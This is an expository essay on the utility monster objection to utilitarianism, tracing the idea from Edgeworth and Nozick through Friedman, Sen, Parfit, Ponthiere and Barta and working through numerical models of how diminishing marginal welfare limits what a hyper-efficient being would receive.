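# Utility monsters and the diminishing welfare returns of resources

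## The utility monster and the rule that feeds it

A utility monster is an imagined being that turns resources into happiness so much better than anyone else that maximizing total happiness would mean giving it nearly everything. The American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the name in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of happiness, or more broadly of welfare, over all beings. The underlying problem of how to divide a fixed stock of goods among people who benefit from it to different degrees is about a century older, and belongs to economics as much as to philosophy.

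### Nozick's case

In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes the utility monster in two sentences. He imagines beings who gain enormously more utility from any sacrifice of others than those others lose. He says that utilitarian theory then "seems to require that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw", which he calls unacceptable.

The context makes it fairly clear that Nozick's target is utilitarianism. He defended side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person however much good it would do elsewhere. Utilitarianism has no such limits. It adds gains and losses together, so a large enough gain to one being outweighs any loss to another. This rarely looks alarming among ordinary people, because nobody gains enough from ruining a neighbour to outweigh the neighbour's loss, but a utility monster would.

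The passage appears in a discussion of animals, and Nozick immediately compared people to the monster. If people always gain more from sacrificing an animal than the animal loses, then people stand to animals roughly as the monster stands to people. He thought that a morality that applied utilitarian reasoning to animals but protected humans with side constraints would therefore leave animals "too subordinate to persons".

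### Welfare, resources and diminishing returns

Welfare is how well a being's life goes for it. Older writers speak of pleasure, satisfaction, happiness or utility, but the differences hardly matter when calculating how to divide resources. A resource is anything scarce and divisible that a being can turn into welfare, such as food, money or energy.

Suppose Ada starts the month with nothing and receives money in hundred-dollar notes. The first note buys food and adds, say, 10 units to her welfare. The second buys a warmer room and adds 5. Her marginal welfare is the welfare that one more note would add, given what she already has. Because it falls with each note, Ada has diminishing returns. If it falls towards zero, her welfare satiates.

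Satiation does not determine whether Ada's total welfare has a ceiling, a limit that no amount of money can lift her past. If each note adds half as much as the one before, so that the notes add 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, the total approaches 20 but never passes it, and 20 is her ceiling. If instead the second note adds a half of 10, the third a third of 10, the fourth a quarter of 10 and so on, marginal welfare still falls towards zero, but the total eventually passes any given number, so her welfare is unbounded. The total grows slowly, however. Ada needs 83 notes to pass 50 units of welfare and 12,367 notes, more than $1.2 million a month, to pass 100. In both cases she reaches a plateau, a stretch of the curve where more money adds practically nothing.

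All of this assumes that one person's welfare can be measured against another's on a single scale, which many economists have denied. Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, quote the economist W. S. Jevons, who wrote in 1871 that one mind's susceptibility might be "a thousand times greater" than another's and that nobody could ever discover the difference. Lionel Robbins pressed a similar doubt in the 1930s, and most economists have sided with him, according to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an essay that defends the comparisons. The doubt is serious, but anyone who uses it to rule out the monster must also give up the claim that a meal does more for a starving man than for a sated one. Everything that follows also assumes that such comparisons make sense.

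### Equal welfare from the last unit

Suppose Ben joins Ada, and they have ten notes to divide. From any starting division, moving a note from Ada to Ben raises total welfare if Ben would gain more from it than Ada would lose. Each such move also narrows the gap between their marginal welfare, because Ben's falls as he receives notes and Ada's rises as she gives them up. The moves stop raising the total when the last note gives each of them the same extra welfare. This leads to the rule that, with diminishing returns, total welfare is highest when everyone's marginal welfare is equal.

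In symbols, let *R* be the stock, *x* Ada's share, and *U* each person's welfare as a function of what that person has. The total is

*W*(*x*) = *U*_Ada(*x*) + *U*_Ben(*R* − *x*),

and at its peak the slope is zero, which gives *U*′_Ada(*x*) = *U*′_Ben(*R* − *x*). Diminishing returns make both curves bend downwards, and this guarantees that the point is a peak and not a trough.

If Ada and Ben have identical curves, the rule gives them five notes each. Arthur Pigou used this reasoning in *The Economics of Welfare* to argue that moving income from a rich man to a poor one "of similar temperament" must raise the sum of satisfaction. Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick Utility Monsters and Experience Machines* (2019) notes that economists still use this argument to defend taxing high incomes.

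Now let Ada be twice as efficient. Her notes add 20, 10, 6.7, 5 and so on, against Ben's 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5.

| Notes to Ada / Ben | Ada's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total | Ada's last note added | Ben's last note added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 45.7 | 22.8 | 68.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 / 4 | 49.0 | 20.8 | 69.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 7 / 3 | 51.9 | 18.3 | 70.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 8 / 2 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 69.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
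| 10 / 0 | 58.6 | 0 | 58.6 | 2.0 | – |

The best division is seven to three, where the last note each person receives adds nearly the same welfare. With units smaller than hundred-dollar notes, the match could be exact. Giving Ada everything is the worst division in the table, well below an even split, even though she gains more from each note than the other person would with the same amount of money.

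The rule of equalising marginal welfare has two exceptions, and utility monsters fall under them. First, marginal welfare need not be equal if one person has already given up everything and the other would still gain more from the next unit. The best division then gives the second person everything. The second exception is increasing marginal welfare, a difficulty that Sen (1979) mentions in a footnote to *Equality of What?*. If each unit adds more welfare than the last, equalising marginal welfare can pick out the worst division instead of the best. For example, if two people each have welfare equal to the square of the units they hold, splitting ten units evenly produces a total welfare of 50, while giving all ten to either person produces 100.

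### Edgeworth's capacities

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth worked on unequal efficiency in 1877, nearly a hundred years before Nozick. In the reconstruction by Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, he asked how to divide a given quantity of stimulus among a given set of sentient beings so as to produce the most pleasure, and he described each being by a formula:

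pleasure = capacity × [*f*(stimulus) − *f*(threshold)].

The function *f* rises more and more slowly, a shape modeled on Gustav Fechner's experiments on stimulus and sensation. The threshold is the level below which the being feels no pleasure. Without the threshold, Ada and Ben are two such beings, one with twice the other's capacity.

Two years later Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus*, derived the division by handing out means in small portions. Everyone first keeps the minimum that brings them to zero happiness. The next portion goes to someone with the highest capacity for pleasure, and the one after that goes to someone else with the same capacity, because returns diminish. Eventually the most capable have so much that another portion would add more happiness for people one grade down, and those people start receiving portions too. People of equal capacity end up with equal means,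 and otherwise the result is "that the more capable of pleasure shall have more means".

Edgeworth saw that "capacity" covers both the total pleasure a person gets from a given amount of means and the extra pleasure they get from a little more. He imagined people of refined tastes who are happier on a bare minimum than sensual people could be on any fortune, while the sensual gain more from each addition. The means should then go mainly to the sensual, because the best distribution depends on what each person gains from an addition rather than on their total pleasure. He also found a limit to inequality. If having nothing causes infinite pain, the best division approaches equality as the stock shrinks, and in a famine even beings with unequal capacities should get equal shares.

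Edgeworth put the theory to ugly use. He wrote in 1877 that a gorilla was never meant "to count for one", and by 1879 he was defending the privileges of the civilised over the savage, of birth, and of men over women on utilitarian grounds, citing what he called "supposed differences of capacity". Baccini argues that the theory made existing hierarchies look like findings of neutral science. That seems right about how Edgeworth used it, but under the formula itself, a unit of pleasure felt by a gorilla adds as much to the sum as one felt by an aristocrat. The inequality comes entirely from his claim that some beings get more pleasure from the same means, for which he had very little evidence.

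### Ignorance as a defence of equality

In *The Economics of Control* (1944), Abba Lerner argued for equal incomes on the grounds that nobody can tell who the efficient people are. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called the proof "interesting and elegant". Suppose either Ada or Ben is twice as efficient as the other, but the person dividing the notes does not know which. An even split yields 68.5 for certain. Giving seven notes to one and three to the other yields 70.2 if the guess is right and 62.6 if it is wrong, which averages 66.4. A right guess gains less than 2 units over the even split, while a wrong one loses nearly 6, because under diminishing returns extra money does little for someone who already has a lot, and having too little hurts the person who goes short.

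Milton Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, tidied the proof before attacking it. He replaced Lerner's appeal to "equal ignorance" with a statistical premise, that when incomes are unequal, how much a person receives is independent of that person's capacity to enjoy it. He then set out what else the proof needs:

- satisfactions that can be compared and added;
- people who care only about their own income;
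- diminishing marginal utility;
- a total income that does not depend on how it is divided.

Lerner himself conceded that the last of these is false, and allowed that equality would have to compromise with incentives.

Friedman objected to Lerner's reliance on ignorance about people's capacity for satisfaction. He argued that talk of this capacity is empty unless somebody could in principle measure it, and that an analysis based on it can hardly be relevant while measurement is impossible but irrelevant once it succeeds. He then imagined a technique that revealed a hundred people in the United States to be enormously more efficient "pleasure machines" than anyone else, so that maximising total utility would require giving each of them an income ten thousand times that of the next most efficient person. He asked whether Lerner would accept that division as the best one. Friedman credited the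 argument essentially to Henry Simons's *Personal Income Taxation* (1938), and concluded that equality is a more fundamental aim than maximising total satisfaction.

A committed utilitarian could reject the moral and accept the hundred fortunes. But the reply works against Lerner, because his defence of equality holds only while we don't know who would gain the most from extra income.

### Sen's pleasure wizard

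Amartya Sen's version is harder to dismiss than these cases because it is less far-fetched. Person A is disabled and gets half the utility that person B, a "pleasure wizard", gets from any given income. Maximising total utility therefore gives B more income. A is then worse off both because he gets less utility from each dollar and because he has fewer dollars. Ben is in A's position in the table above. The even split leaves him 22.8 units behind Ada, and the division with the highest total leaves him 33.5 behind.

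Sen, who had first made the argument in a 1973 book, limited it to people who, when income is divided equally, have less welfare than others and would also gain less from an extra dollar. A disabled person might well gain more from that dollar, by spending it on care or equipment, and utilitarianism would then give them the money. The argument also does not require that disadvantage always come first, because giving it even some weight alongside efficiency departs from the utilitarian formula.

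When people are identical, the rule equalises marginal welfare and, as a by-product, total welfare. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity". The philosopher Richard Hare had argued that giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests leads to utilitarianism. Sen replied that once people differ, equal weight could mean equal concern for the next unit or equal concern for how each life goes overall, and the two can conflict.

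### From more to everything

Edgeworth's aristocrats, Friedman's hundred and Sen's wizard all get more than other people, but none of them gets everything, because diminishing returns stop the transfers at some point, even if the resulting distribution is ugly. Only Nozick's monster consumes everyone. It differs from the others because Nozick describes it as gaining more from *any* sacrifice than others lose, including the last one, when it already holds nearly everything and the others have almost nothing left to give.

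As a condition on marginal welfare this is very demanding. To take the whole stock *R*, the monster must satisfy

*U*′_monster(*R*) ≥ *U*′_other(0)

for every other being. Its gain from the final unit has to match what a first unit would do for someone with nothing. Ada fails badly, since her tenth note adds 2 where Ben's first would add 10. She would pass if her returns were constant, each note adding 20 however many she had, and then all ten would go to her. Derek Parfit later objected that nobody can imagine a life as good as the monster's would have to be, but the condition is on how much the monster still gains at the end, not on how well off it is by then. Nozick met it by stipulation. What would a being's welfare curve have to look like to meet it in fact?

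## Why a high welfare ceiling is not enough

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, assumed that a utility monster needs an extraordinarily good life, and his doubts about the monster depend on that assumption.

Parfit asked readers to imagine the world's several billion people on starvation rations, with everything else going to the monster. A small fraction of the monster's resources would relieve their misery. For this division to still produce the greatest sum of happiness, he reasoned, the monster's life would have to be millions of times better than any human life. Nobody can imagine a life a million times as much worth living as that of the luckiest person they know. The gap would resemble the one between the best human life and the life of a barely conscious oyster. Parfit called the monster a deep impossibility, meaning that it would require a major change in the laws of nature,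 and thought that this weakened the example.

He did not dismiss it, though. He wrote that even a deep impossibility can be a partial test of a moral principle, and he went on to describe a monster made of very many poor lives, which he thought people could imagine. He also offered utilitarians a second reply, that if we could really picture such a god-like being, we might begin to doubt that we have a right to equality with it.

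In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa doubts that the laws of nature limit how much welfare a being can have. Stroppa adds that people who cannot picture how good the monster's life is can still judge that no amount of goodness in it would be enough. Both points seem fair, but neither addresses whether the monster needs such a good life in the first place, as Parfit assumes.

### Levels and gains

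Ponthiere (2024), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, argues that a high welfare ceiling is not enough to make someone a utility monster. A being attracts resources because a little more would raise its welfare a lot, however well off it already is. He illustrates this with two people dividing a cake, one of whom has a much steeper welfare curve. Shifting that curve down until its owner is the worse off of the two does not change the division that maximises total welfare, so the person with the steep curve still gets almost the whole cake.

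A utility monster can be worse off than the people it deprives. Suppose Ada, who had ten hundred-dollar notes to divide with Ben, has an illness that lowers her welfare by 100 units however much money she has. With seven notes she is now at −48.1, while Ben is at 18.3 with three. Every total in their table falls by 100, so seven to three is still the best division. Adding a constant to a welfare curve doesn't change its slope, and the best division depends only on the slopes.

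This answers Parfit's claim about the level of the monster's welfare, but part of his objection still holds. To take a whole stock of *R* units, the monster must gain at least as much from the last unit as a person with nothing would gain from their first. If its returns diminish, it gained at least as much from every earlier unit, so its total gain is at least *R* times what a first unit is worth to an ordinary person. With one unit for each of eight billion people, the monster must gain at least eight billion times that value. Its total gain must therefore be enormous, so Parfit was right that something about the monster has to be, but the gain could start from a very low level of welfare. Ponthiere accepts Parfit's conclusion that a single utility monster cannot exist and rejects only the premise about levels.

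A being could gain more from resources than everyone else combined and still have a bad life. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell shares Parfit's doubts about the original case and finds it plausible that there is a cap on how good a life can be, but he thinks there is no plausible cap on how bad suffering can be in total. He therefore imagines a monster that is unkillable, extremely long-lived and in agony at every moment. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this monster a year of torture.

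### One thousand people and a monster

When everyone has diminishing returns, whether the monster gets everything depends only on whether its last unit adds more welfare than another person's first unit would. The monster gains least from a unit when it holds the whole stock, and an ordinary person gains most when they have nothing. If the monster still gains more in that case, it also gains more at every other division.

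Suppose 1,000 people and one monster share 1,000 units of a resource. A person with *r* units has welfare 1 − e^(−*r*), which starts at 0 and approaches a ceiling of 1. Marginal welfare is e^(−*r*), which is 1 for someone with nothing, 0.37 for someone with one unit and 0.14 for someone with two. Without the monster, each person would get one unit and have a welfare of 0.632.

The monster's welfare is

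*C* × (1 − e^(−*r*/*k*)).

Here *C* is its ceiling and *k* is its satiation scale, the amount of additional resources over which its marginal welfare falls substantially (in this formula, to 37% of what it was). Its marginal welfare is (*C*/*k*) × e^(−*r*/*k*).

Take a monster with a ceiling of 1,000,000 and a satiation scale of 1. It gets a million times as much welfare as a person does from any given amount of resources. If it receives *m* units and each person receives *h*, equalising marginal welfare gives

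1,000,000 × e^(−*m*) = e^(−*h*), so *m* = *h* + ln 1,000,000 = *h* + 13.82.

The shares must also add up to the stock, so 1,000*h* + *m* = 1,000. Solving the two equations gives *h* = 0.985 and *m* = 14.8. The monster gets about 1.5% of the resources, and each person's welfare falls from 0.632 to 0.627. This share puts the monster within 0.4 of its welfare ceiling, so giving it the other 985 units would add less than 0.4 to its welfare and reduce the people's total welfare by 627.

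Raising this quickly sated monster's welfare ceiling from a million to a billion gets it only about 6.9 more units. With a satiation scale of 1, it would need a ceiling of at least e^1,000, a number with 435 digits, to take everything.

A slowly sated monster, with the same ceiling of 1,000,000 but a higher satiation scale of 1,000, gains less at first. Its first unit adds about 1,000 to its welfare, compared with about 632,000 for the quickly sated monster. But its marginal welfare hardly falls from one unit to the next. Even when it holds all 1,000 units, its marginal welfare is 1,000 × e^(−1), or about 368, compared with 1 for a person with nothing, so it receives every unit.

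The slowly sated monster takes nearly seventy times as much as the quickly sated monster but ends up with far less welfare, about 632,000 compared with 999,999.6. With a satiation scale of 1,000, it would have taken the whole stock at any ceiling above about 2,718.

### A being without a ceiling

Removing the ceiling altogether is not enough to make a monster. Consider a being with welfare ln(1 + *r*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Its welfare grows without limit, but its marginal welfare, 1/(1 + *r*), falls towards zero. Among 1,000 people with the same curve, the being gets an equal share of just under one unit. If the people instead have the curve from the worked example, which caps welfare at 1, the being gets 1.7 units. Even all 1,000 units would only raise its welfare to 6.9.

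A being can therefore have a welfare ceiling or not, and absorb a given stock of resources or not, in any of the four combinations. The table uses the same 1,000 people and 1,000 units as before.

| | Takes everything | Takes very little |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a ceiling** | 1,000,000 × (1 − e^(−*r*/1,000)) | 1,000,000 × (1 − e^(−*r*)), which takes 14.8 units |
| **Has no ceiling** | 2*r*, with constant returns | ln(1 + *r*), which takes 1.7 units |

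The independence holds for a given stock. If a being has both a ceiling and diminishing returns, its marginal welfare must eventually fall towards zero, so a large enough stock will always leave something for others. The slowly sated monster receives everything until the stock exceeds about 6,908 units, so the 1,000 people get nothing from a stock of 1,000 units. Half of every unit beyond 6,908 goes to the monster, and the people share the other half.

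Common definitions of the monster tend to name a property that does not determine how much it takes. Chappell describes it as more efficient than ordinary people at turning resources into welfare, "with no upper limit", but the slowly sated monster has an upper limit and still takes everything. In *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ghatanathoah (2012) reads Nozick's monster as a creature without diminishing returns. That is closer, but the slowly sated monster does have diminishing returns, since its marginal welfare drops from 1,000 to 368 as it consumes the stock. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) find the word "monster" pejorative and use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving welfare from resources. The quickly sated monster is a super-beneficiary by a factor of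 a million, but it takes only 1.5% of the stock.

A ceiling does matter in a related problem. Stroppa compares whole populations instead of ways to divide a stock of resources, and considers the claim that for any population there is a better one consisting of a single individual. On a view that ranks populations by total welfare, this follows if welfare has no ceiling, because one being could always have more welfare than any given population combined. With a ceiling, the claim fails, because a large enough population of happy people would have more total welfare than one being could reach. This problem involves comparing levels of welfare rather than marginal gains, since no resources are transferred.

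### Taking almost everything

Ponthiere thinks the condition for taking everything is too narrow, because a being that leaves people very little is still a utility monster. He therefore defines a weaker condition. Let *q* be an equal share of the stock, and let *S* be a fraction that is at least 0 and less than 1. A being is an S-utility monster if maximising total welfare leaves each of the *N* ordinary people with at most *S* × *q*.

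To test for this, give each ordinary person exactly *S* × *q* and the monster the rest. The being qualifies if its marginal welfare is then at least as high as that of every other person:

*U*′_monster(*R* − *N* × *S* × *q*) ≥ *U*′_other(*S* × *q*).

With *S* = 0, this becomes the condition for taking everything, and the slowly sated monster meets even that. The quickly sated one leaves each person 98.6% of an equal share, so it qualifies only if *S* is at least 0.986. Hardly anyone would call leaving people that much monstrous. Ponthiere says that the choice of *S* is an ethical question, and gives a tenth of an equal share as an example of a possible threshold.

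The test compares the monster with one person at a time, even when millions are hungry, because a unit can go to only one of them or be split into pieces that together do about as much good as one unit. Adding more people at zero therefore doesn't make the comparison harder for the monster, but enlarging the stock does, because the monster has to keep gaining until the stock runs out.

The definition has an awkward consequence, which Ponthiere points out himself. If an exact duplicate of the monster appears, the original no longer gains more than everyone else, and neither of them is an S-utility monster. Yet two beings that strip everyone else bare are hardly less objectionable than one, and Nozick wrote of monsters in the plural. Ponthiere therefore adds a collective version, which he developed to study groups of long-lived people. Let there be *O* beings with identical, highly sensitive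 curves, and let *q* now be the stock divided by *N* + *O*. Together they are an S-collective utility monster if

*U*′_member((*R* − *N* × *S* × *q*)/*O*) ≥ *U*′_other(*S* × *q*).

The test for a group is easier to pass than the test for a single being, because each member only has to absorb its own share of what the group takes. For example, the quickly sated monster's marginal welfare stays above 1 until it holds 13.8 units. One such being alone would take 14.8 of the 1,000 units, but 73 of them would take all 1,000 and leave the 1,000 people with nothing.

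### Returns that level off above zero

Marginal welfare can also fall at first and then level off above zero. Suppose the monster's marginal welfare starts at 10 and drops quickly towards 0.5, as it would if its welfare were 0.5*r* + 9.5 × (1 − e^(−*r*)). The monster then has diminishing returns but never satiates.

The monster gets the first few units. People then start receiving resources, because a first unit is worth 1 to each of them, and continue until each has 0.69 units and their marginal welfare has fallen to 0.5. Everything after that goes to the monster. It gets 307 units out of 1,000, 9,307 out of 10,000, and 999,307 out of a million. Each person's welfare stays at 0.5, half of what it could be, no matter how rich the world becomes.

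How bad this is for people depends on where the monster's marginal welfare settles. If it settles at 1 or above, they get nothing, however large the stock. If it settles at 0.01, each person gets 4.6 units and a welfare of 0.99, and the monster gets the rest. With a stock of a million units, the monster's share is 99.5%, and each person has less than half a percent of an equal share. By Ponthiere's measure this is a monster even for a very small *S*, but people are only 1% short of their maximum possible welfare. *S* measures the resources people lose, which can be a poor guide to how much welfare they lose.

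### Barta's bestiary

In *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, Barta (2021) sorts monsters by the shape of their welfare curves and asks which are objectionable. A person's "optimum" here is the highest welfare that resources could give them.

| Barta's type | The monster's marginal welfare | What others get, according to Barta |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | High and constant | Nothing |
| Sub-optimal | Low and constant | Some resources first, but never their optimum |
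| Para-optimal | Falls towards zero, with total welfare under a ceiling | Nearly their optimum |
| Optimal | Falls to zero at a finite amount | Their optimum, if there is enough |
| Supra-optimal | Rises | Their optimum, before the monster takes the rest |

Barta illustrates the Universal type with a person whose stomach empties through an opening as it fills, so eating never stops being a pleasure. The Sub-optimal type behaves in the long run like the monster whose marginal welfare settles at 0.5.

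The classification usefully separates constant from diminishing returns, but it leaves out the satiation scale. Both monsters with a ceiling of 1,000,000 are Para-optimal, a type Barta considers acceptable because others end up close to their optimum. They do when resources are unlimited, as in Barta's description. With 1,000 units, the quickly sated monster barely affects other people, while the slowly sated one leaves them with nothing.

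The Supra-optimal row is also doubtful. A being with welfare *r*²/1,000 has rising returns and gains almost nothing from its first unit. If there are only 100 units, people should get them all. But if there are 1,000, the people should get nothing, because giving all the units to this being produces a total of 1,000, against 632 if the people share them equally, and no division in between produces more than 1,000. None of the types fits ln(1 + *r*), whose marginal welfare falls towards zero although its total has no ceiling.

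Barta's main argument against most of these monsters is that they demand the impossible. If a being always gains from more resources, *x* units are never enough, because *x* + 1 would be better. Barta infers that the being requires infinite resources. Nobody can supply those, and nobody can have a duty to do what is impossible, so moral theory can ignore any such monster. This argument rules out every type except the Optimal one.

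The inference fails because a utilitarian has to choose the best division of the resources there are, and giving 1,000 units to the slowly sated monster is possible. Giving it 1,001 would be better still, but that creates no duty to supply them, let alone an infinite number. The argument would also rule out the ordinary people in the worked example, since they too always gain a little from another unit and never reach their ceiling.

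Barta sees the first difficulty and concedes that one could redefine the monster as a being that demands all *possible* resources. He replies that this would only mean using everything available to increase the welfare of the universe, and that there is nothing absurd about this. But Nozick was objecting to exactly that use of resources, and limiting the monster's demand to what the universe contains would not make it more acceptable to the people who go without.

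Barta's second argument, about psychology, is more promising because it concerns the welfare curve itself. Barta thinks that constant returns and unlimited welfare are both probably impossible, since the first would require a mind that consumption never changes and the second would require a finite mind to hold infinite welfare. Perhaps they are, but infinite welfare is never needed when the stock of resources is finite, and the slowly sated monster needs neither. Its returns diminish with every unit and its welfare has a ceiling, but it still takes everything because 1,000 units are not enough to sate it.

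## How large a share a monster takes when its returns diminish

The slowly sated monster took everything because its marginal welfare had barely begun to fall when the stock ran out. With most diminishing curves, the monster takes only a share and other people keep the rest. The size of that share depends on the monster's efficiency and on how fast its marginal welfare falls.

### Constant curvature

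In the standard model, a being with *r* units of resources has marginal welfare proportional to *r*^(−η). The exponent η, called the curvature, measures how fast marginal welfare falls as resources grow. For a given η, doubling a being's resources cuts its marginal welfare by the same proportion whether the being is rich or poor. Marginal welfare falls to 71% of what it was at η = 0.5, to a half at η = 1, and to a quarter at η = 2. At η = 0, returns are constant. Welfare itself is *r*^(1−η)/(1−η), or ln *r* when η = 1. It has a ceiling only if η is above 1.

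Suppose the monster has the same curvature as humans but is *A* times as efficient, so that any given step, say from one unit to two, adds *A* times as much to its welfare as to a human's. If the monster holds *m* units and each human holds *h*, equalising marginal welfare gives

*A* × *m*^(−η) = *h*^(−η),

*m*/*h* = *A*^(1/η).

The monster gets the same multiple of a human's share regardless of the size of the stock. With *N* humans, its fraction of the whole is *A*^(1/η) / (*N* + *A*^(1/η)).

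The table applies this to a single monster with *A* = 1,000,000 in a world of 8 billion humans. It includes η = 1.26 because that is a well-known estimate for people.

| Curvature η | Monster's share, as a multiple of a human's | Monster's share of everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 trillion | 99.2% |
| 1 | 1 million | 0.0125% |
| 1.26 | about 58,000 | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0000125% |

If an equal share of the world's resources were worth $10,000 a year, the monster would leave each human about $79 at η = 0.5. At η = 1, it would take only $1.25 from each. The monster takes so much at η = 0.5 because its marginal welfare falls slowly. A being has to quadruple its resources to halve its marginal welfare, so the monster's millionfold advantage disappears only when it has a trillion times as much as each human has. At η = 2, that happens when it has a thousand times as much.

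The satiation scale *k*, which mattered so much in the exponential examples, has no separate role here. Stretching a constant-curvature curve sideways by a factor of *k* multiplies marginal welfare by *k*^(η−1), which is the same as changing *A*. At η = 2, stretching the curve a hundredfold makes its owner a hundred times as efficient. At η = 1, it leaves marginal welfare unchanged, because ln(*r*/*k*) is ln *r* minus a constant.

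The Effective Altruism Forum post *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* gives one reason why marginal welfare would follow a power of resources ("isoelastic" is the economists' word for constant curvature). Someone who spends sensibly takes the best opportunities first. Suppose the amount of spending that can do at least *x* units of good per dollar is proportional to *x*^(−α), which is a Pareto distribution. Then after the first *E* dollars, the next dollar does good in proportion to *E*^(−1/α), which is constant curvature with η = 1/α. If α is 1, welfare is logarithmic, and spending ten times as much leaves opportunities a tenth as good.

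In this picture, a monster can also be an efficient consumer in two ways. If its opportunities are each *A* times as good as a human's, it takes *A*^(1/η) human shares. If it instead has *A* times as many opportunities of the same quality, it takes *A* human shares at any curvature, because it must spend *A* times as much to use up the same fraction of them. The derivation is weakest for the first few dollars, where it assumes there is no limit on how good opportunities can be.

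Network engineers use the same formula to share out bandwidth. Allybokus, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2018), in *Lower Bounds for the Fair Resource Allocation Problem*, write α for the curvature and give each user a weight, which corresponds to *A*. Setting α to 0 maximises total traffic, setting it to 1 gives what engineers call proportional fairness, and letting it grow without limit approaches the rule that makes the smallest share as large as possible. The weights matter less as curvature rises, and at η = 10 a monster a million times as efficient as a human gets only about four times a human's share.

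Allybokus and colleagues also derive a guaranteed minimum for each user. Applied to one stock and one monster, their result implies that at any curvature of 1 or more, a human gets at least 1/(*N* + *A*) of the stock, the share that logarithmic welfare would give. With a million-fold monster and 8 billion humans, that is more than 99.98% of an equal share. The analogy with networks is limited, though, because a network operator chooses the weights and can lower a greedy user's, while a utilitarian has to take *A* as a fact about the monster.

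### The hundred pleasure machines

Friedman imagined a hundred Americans with incomes ten thousand times anyone else's, but he described their efficiency only as "enormously" greater, without giving a figure. The formula can be used to calculate that figure, as well as how much everyone else would lose to the hundred.

The United States had about 144 million people in 1947. If all the others had equal incomes, the hundred would together receive as much as a million ordinary people, or roughly 0.7% of the total. Everyone else would keep 99.3% of an equal share, so the inequality would be extreme but cause almost no deprivation. The example may still serve Friedman's purpose against Lerner, but it doesn't support the idea that efficient beings would leave the rest of us with nothing.

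A pleasure machine needs *A* = 10,000^η to justify an income 10,000 times a human's. The second column below gives this value for each curvature η, and the other two show how efficient one being would have to be to take half, or 99%, of all resources in a world of 8 billion humans.

| Curvature η | *A* for Friedman's incomes | *A* to take half of everything | *A* to take 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | about 89,000 | about 890,000 |
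| 1 | 10,000 | 8 billion | 792 billion |
| 1.26 | about 110,000 | about 3 trillion | about 980 trillion |
| 2 | 100 million | 6.4 × 10^19 | 6.3 × 10^23 |

The same incomes could reflect a hundredfold difference in efficiency or a hundred-million-fold one. Anyone who finds the hundred fortunes absurd may be reacting to the incomes without a clear idea of how much better the owners are supposed to be at enjoying money.

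### Efficiency can make up for curvature

Diminishing returns raise the efficiency a utility monster needs to take most of the world, but at any curvature η, a sufficiently efficient monster still takes it. In the first table, a monster a million times as efficient as a human (*A* = 1,000,000) takes a negligible share when η is 1 or more, but a more efficient one would take more. With logarithmic welfare (η = 1), the monster's share is *A*/(*N* + *A*), where *N* is the number of humans, so it takes half the world when *A* = *N*. In general, it takes half when *A* = *N*^η, a threshold that rises very steeply with η.

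The monster satiates in every row of both tables, in the sense that its marginal welfare falls towards zero. Satiation therefore can't rule out absorption unless something also limits *A*. An argument that a superhuman mind would "surely get bored eventually" shows at most that η is above zero.

One source on how large *A* might be is *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts. Participants estimated what share of all digital welfare would come from super-beneficiaries, defined as digital minds with over 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human, ten years after the creation of the first digital mind. Many doubted that such minds could exist so soon, because building them would need technical breakthroughs, and some saw little commercial reason to build them at all.

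A mind with a thousandfold capacity might also need more resources to run, so it wouldn't necessarily be a thousand times as efficient. If its efficiency were also a thousandfold (*A* = 1,000), it would take a thousand human shares at η = 1 and about 32 at η = 2. Even at η = 0.5 it would take a million, only 0.0125% of a world of 8 billion. The survey's threshold is far below what a single absorbing monster needs, but it is only a lower limit used to define a category. The participants' doubts are about the first ten years and about incentives, so they don't put an upper limit on *A*.

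### A positive share can be too small to live on

In the constant-curvature model, a human always gets something, because marginal welfare *r*^(−η) grows without limit as *r* approaches zero. However efficient the monster is, a small enough first share does more good for a human than for the monster. Other reasonable curves have finite marginal welfare at zero, so a human may get nothing. *The Water Puzzle and Marginal Utility Optimization* (2024) divides one unit of resources among projects that each return *ax*/(1 + *x*) on an investment of *x*, where *a* measures how good the project is. A project's marginal return starts at *a* and falls to *a*/4 if it receives the whole unit. If there are two projects and one is at least four times as good as the other, the better one should therefore get everything.

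If people and the monster both have curves of this shape, and there are 8 billion units for 8 billion people, the monster takes the whole stock once *A* reaches about 6.4 × 10^19. Far from zero, this curve behaves just like one with η = 2, but with η = 2 the same *A* would leave people with half the stock. The difference comes entirely from how much a person with almost nothing gains from a little more.

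Real people need a minimum amount of resources to live, so their marginal welfare is close to zero below that minimum and then jumps, rather than rising to infinity as resources approach zero. A person with a thousandth of a day's food gains almost nothing from another thousandth, because they will starve either way. The $79 a year in the first example is a positive share, but nobody could survive on it.

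The rule of equalising marginal welfare also fails when people need a minimum to survive, because it depends on returns that diminish at every level. For example, 1,000 people might share 3,000 units with one monster that has logarithmic welfare and *A* = 1,000. Since *A* equals the number of people, the formula gives the monster half the stock and each person 1.5 units. If a person needs 1 unit to stay alive, anyone with less dies and counts as zero, and a survivor with *r* units has a welfare of ln *r*.

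At 1.5 units, everybody lives and has a welfare of 0.41. Marginal welfare is 0.67 for the monster and for every person, so the rule's condition holds and no small transfer would raise the total. But giving the monster one person's entire 1.5 units would raise it, because the monster gains about 1.0 while the person loses only 0.41.

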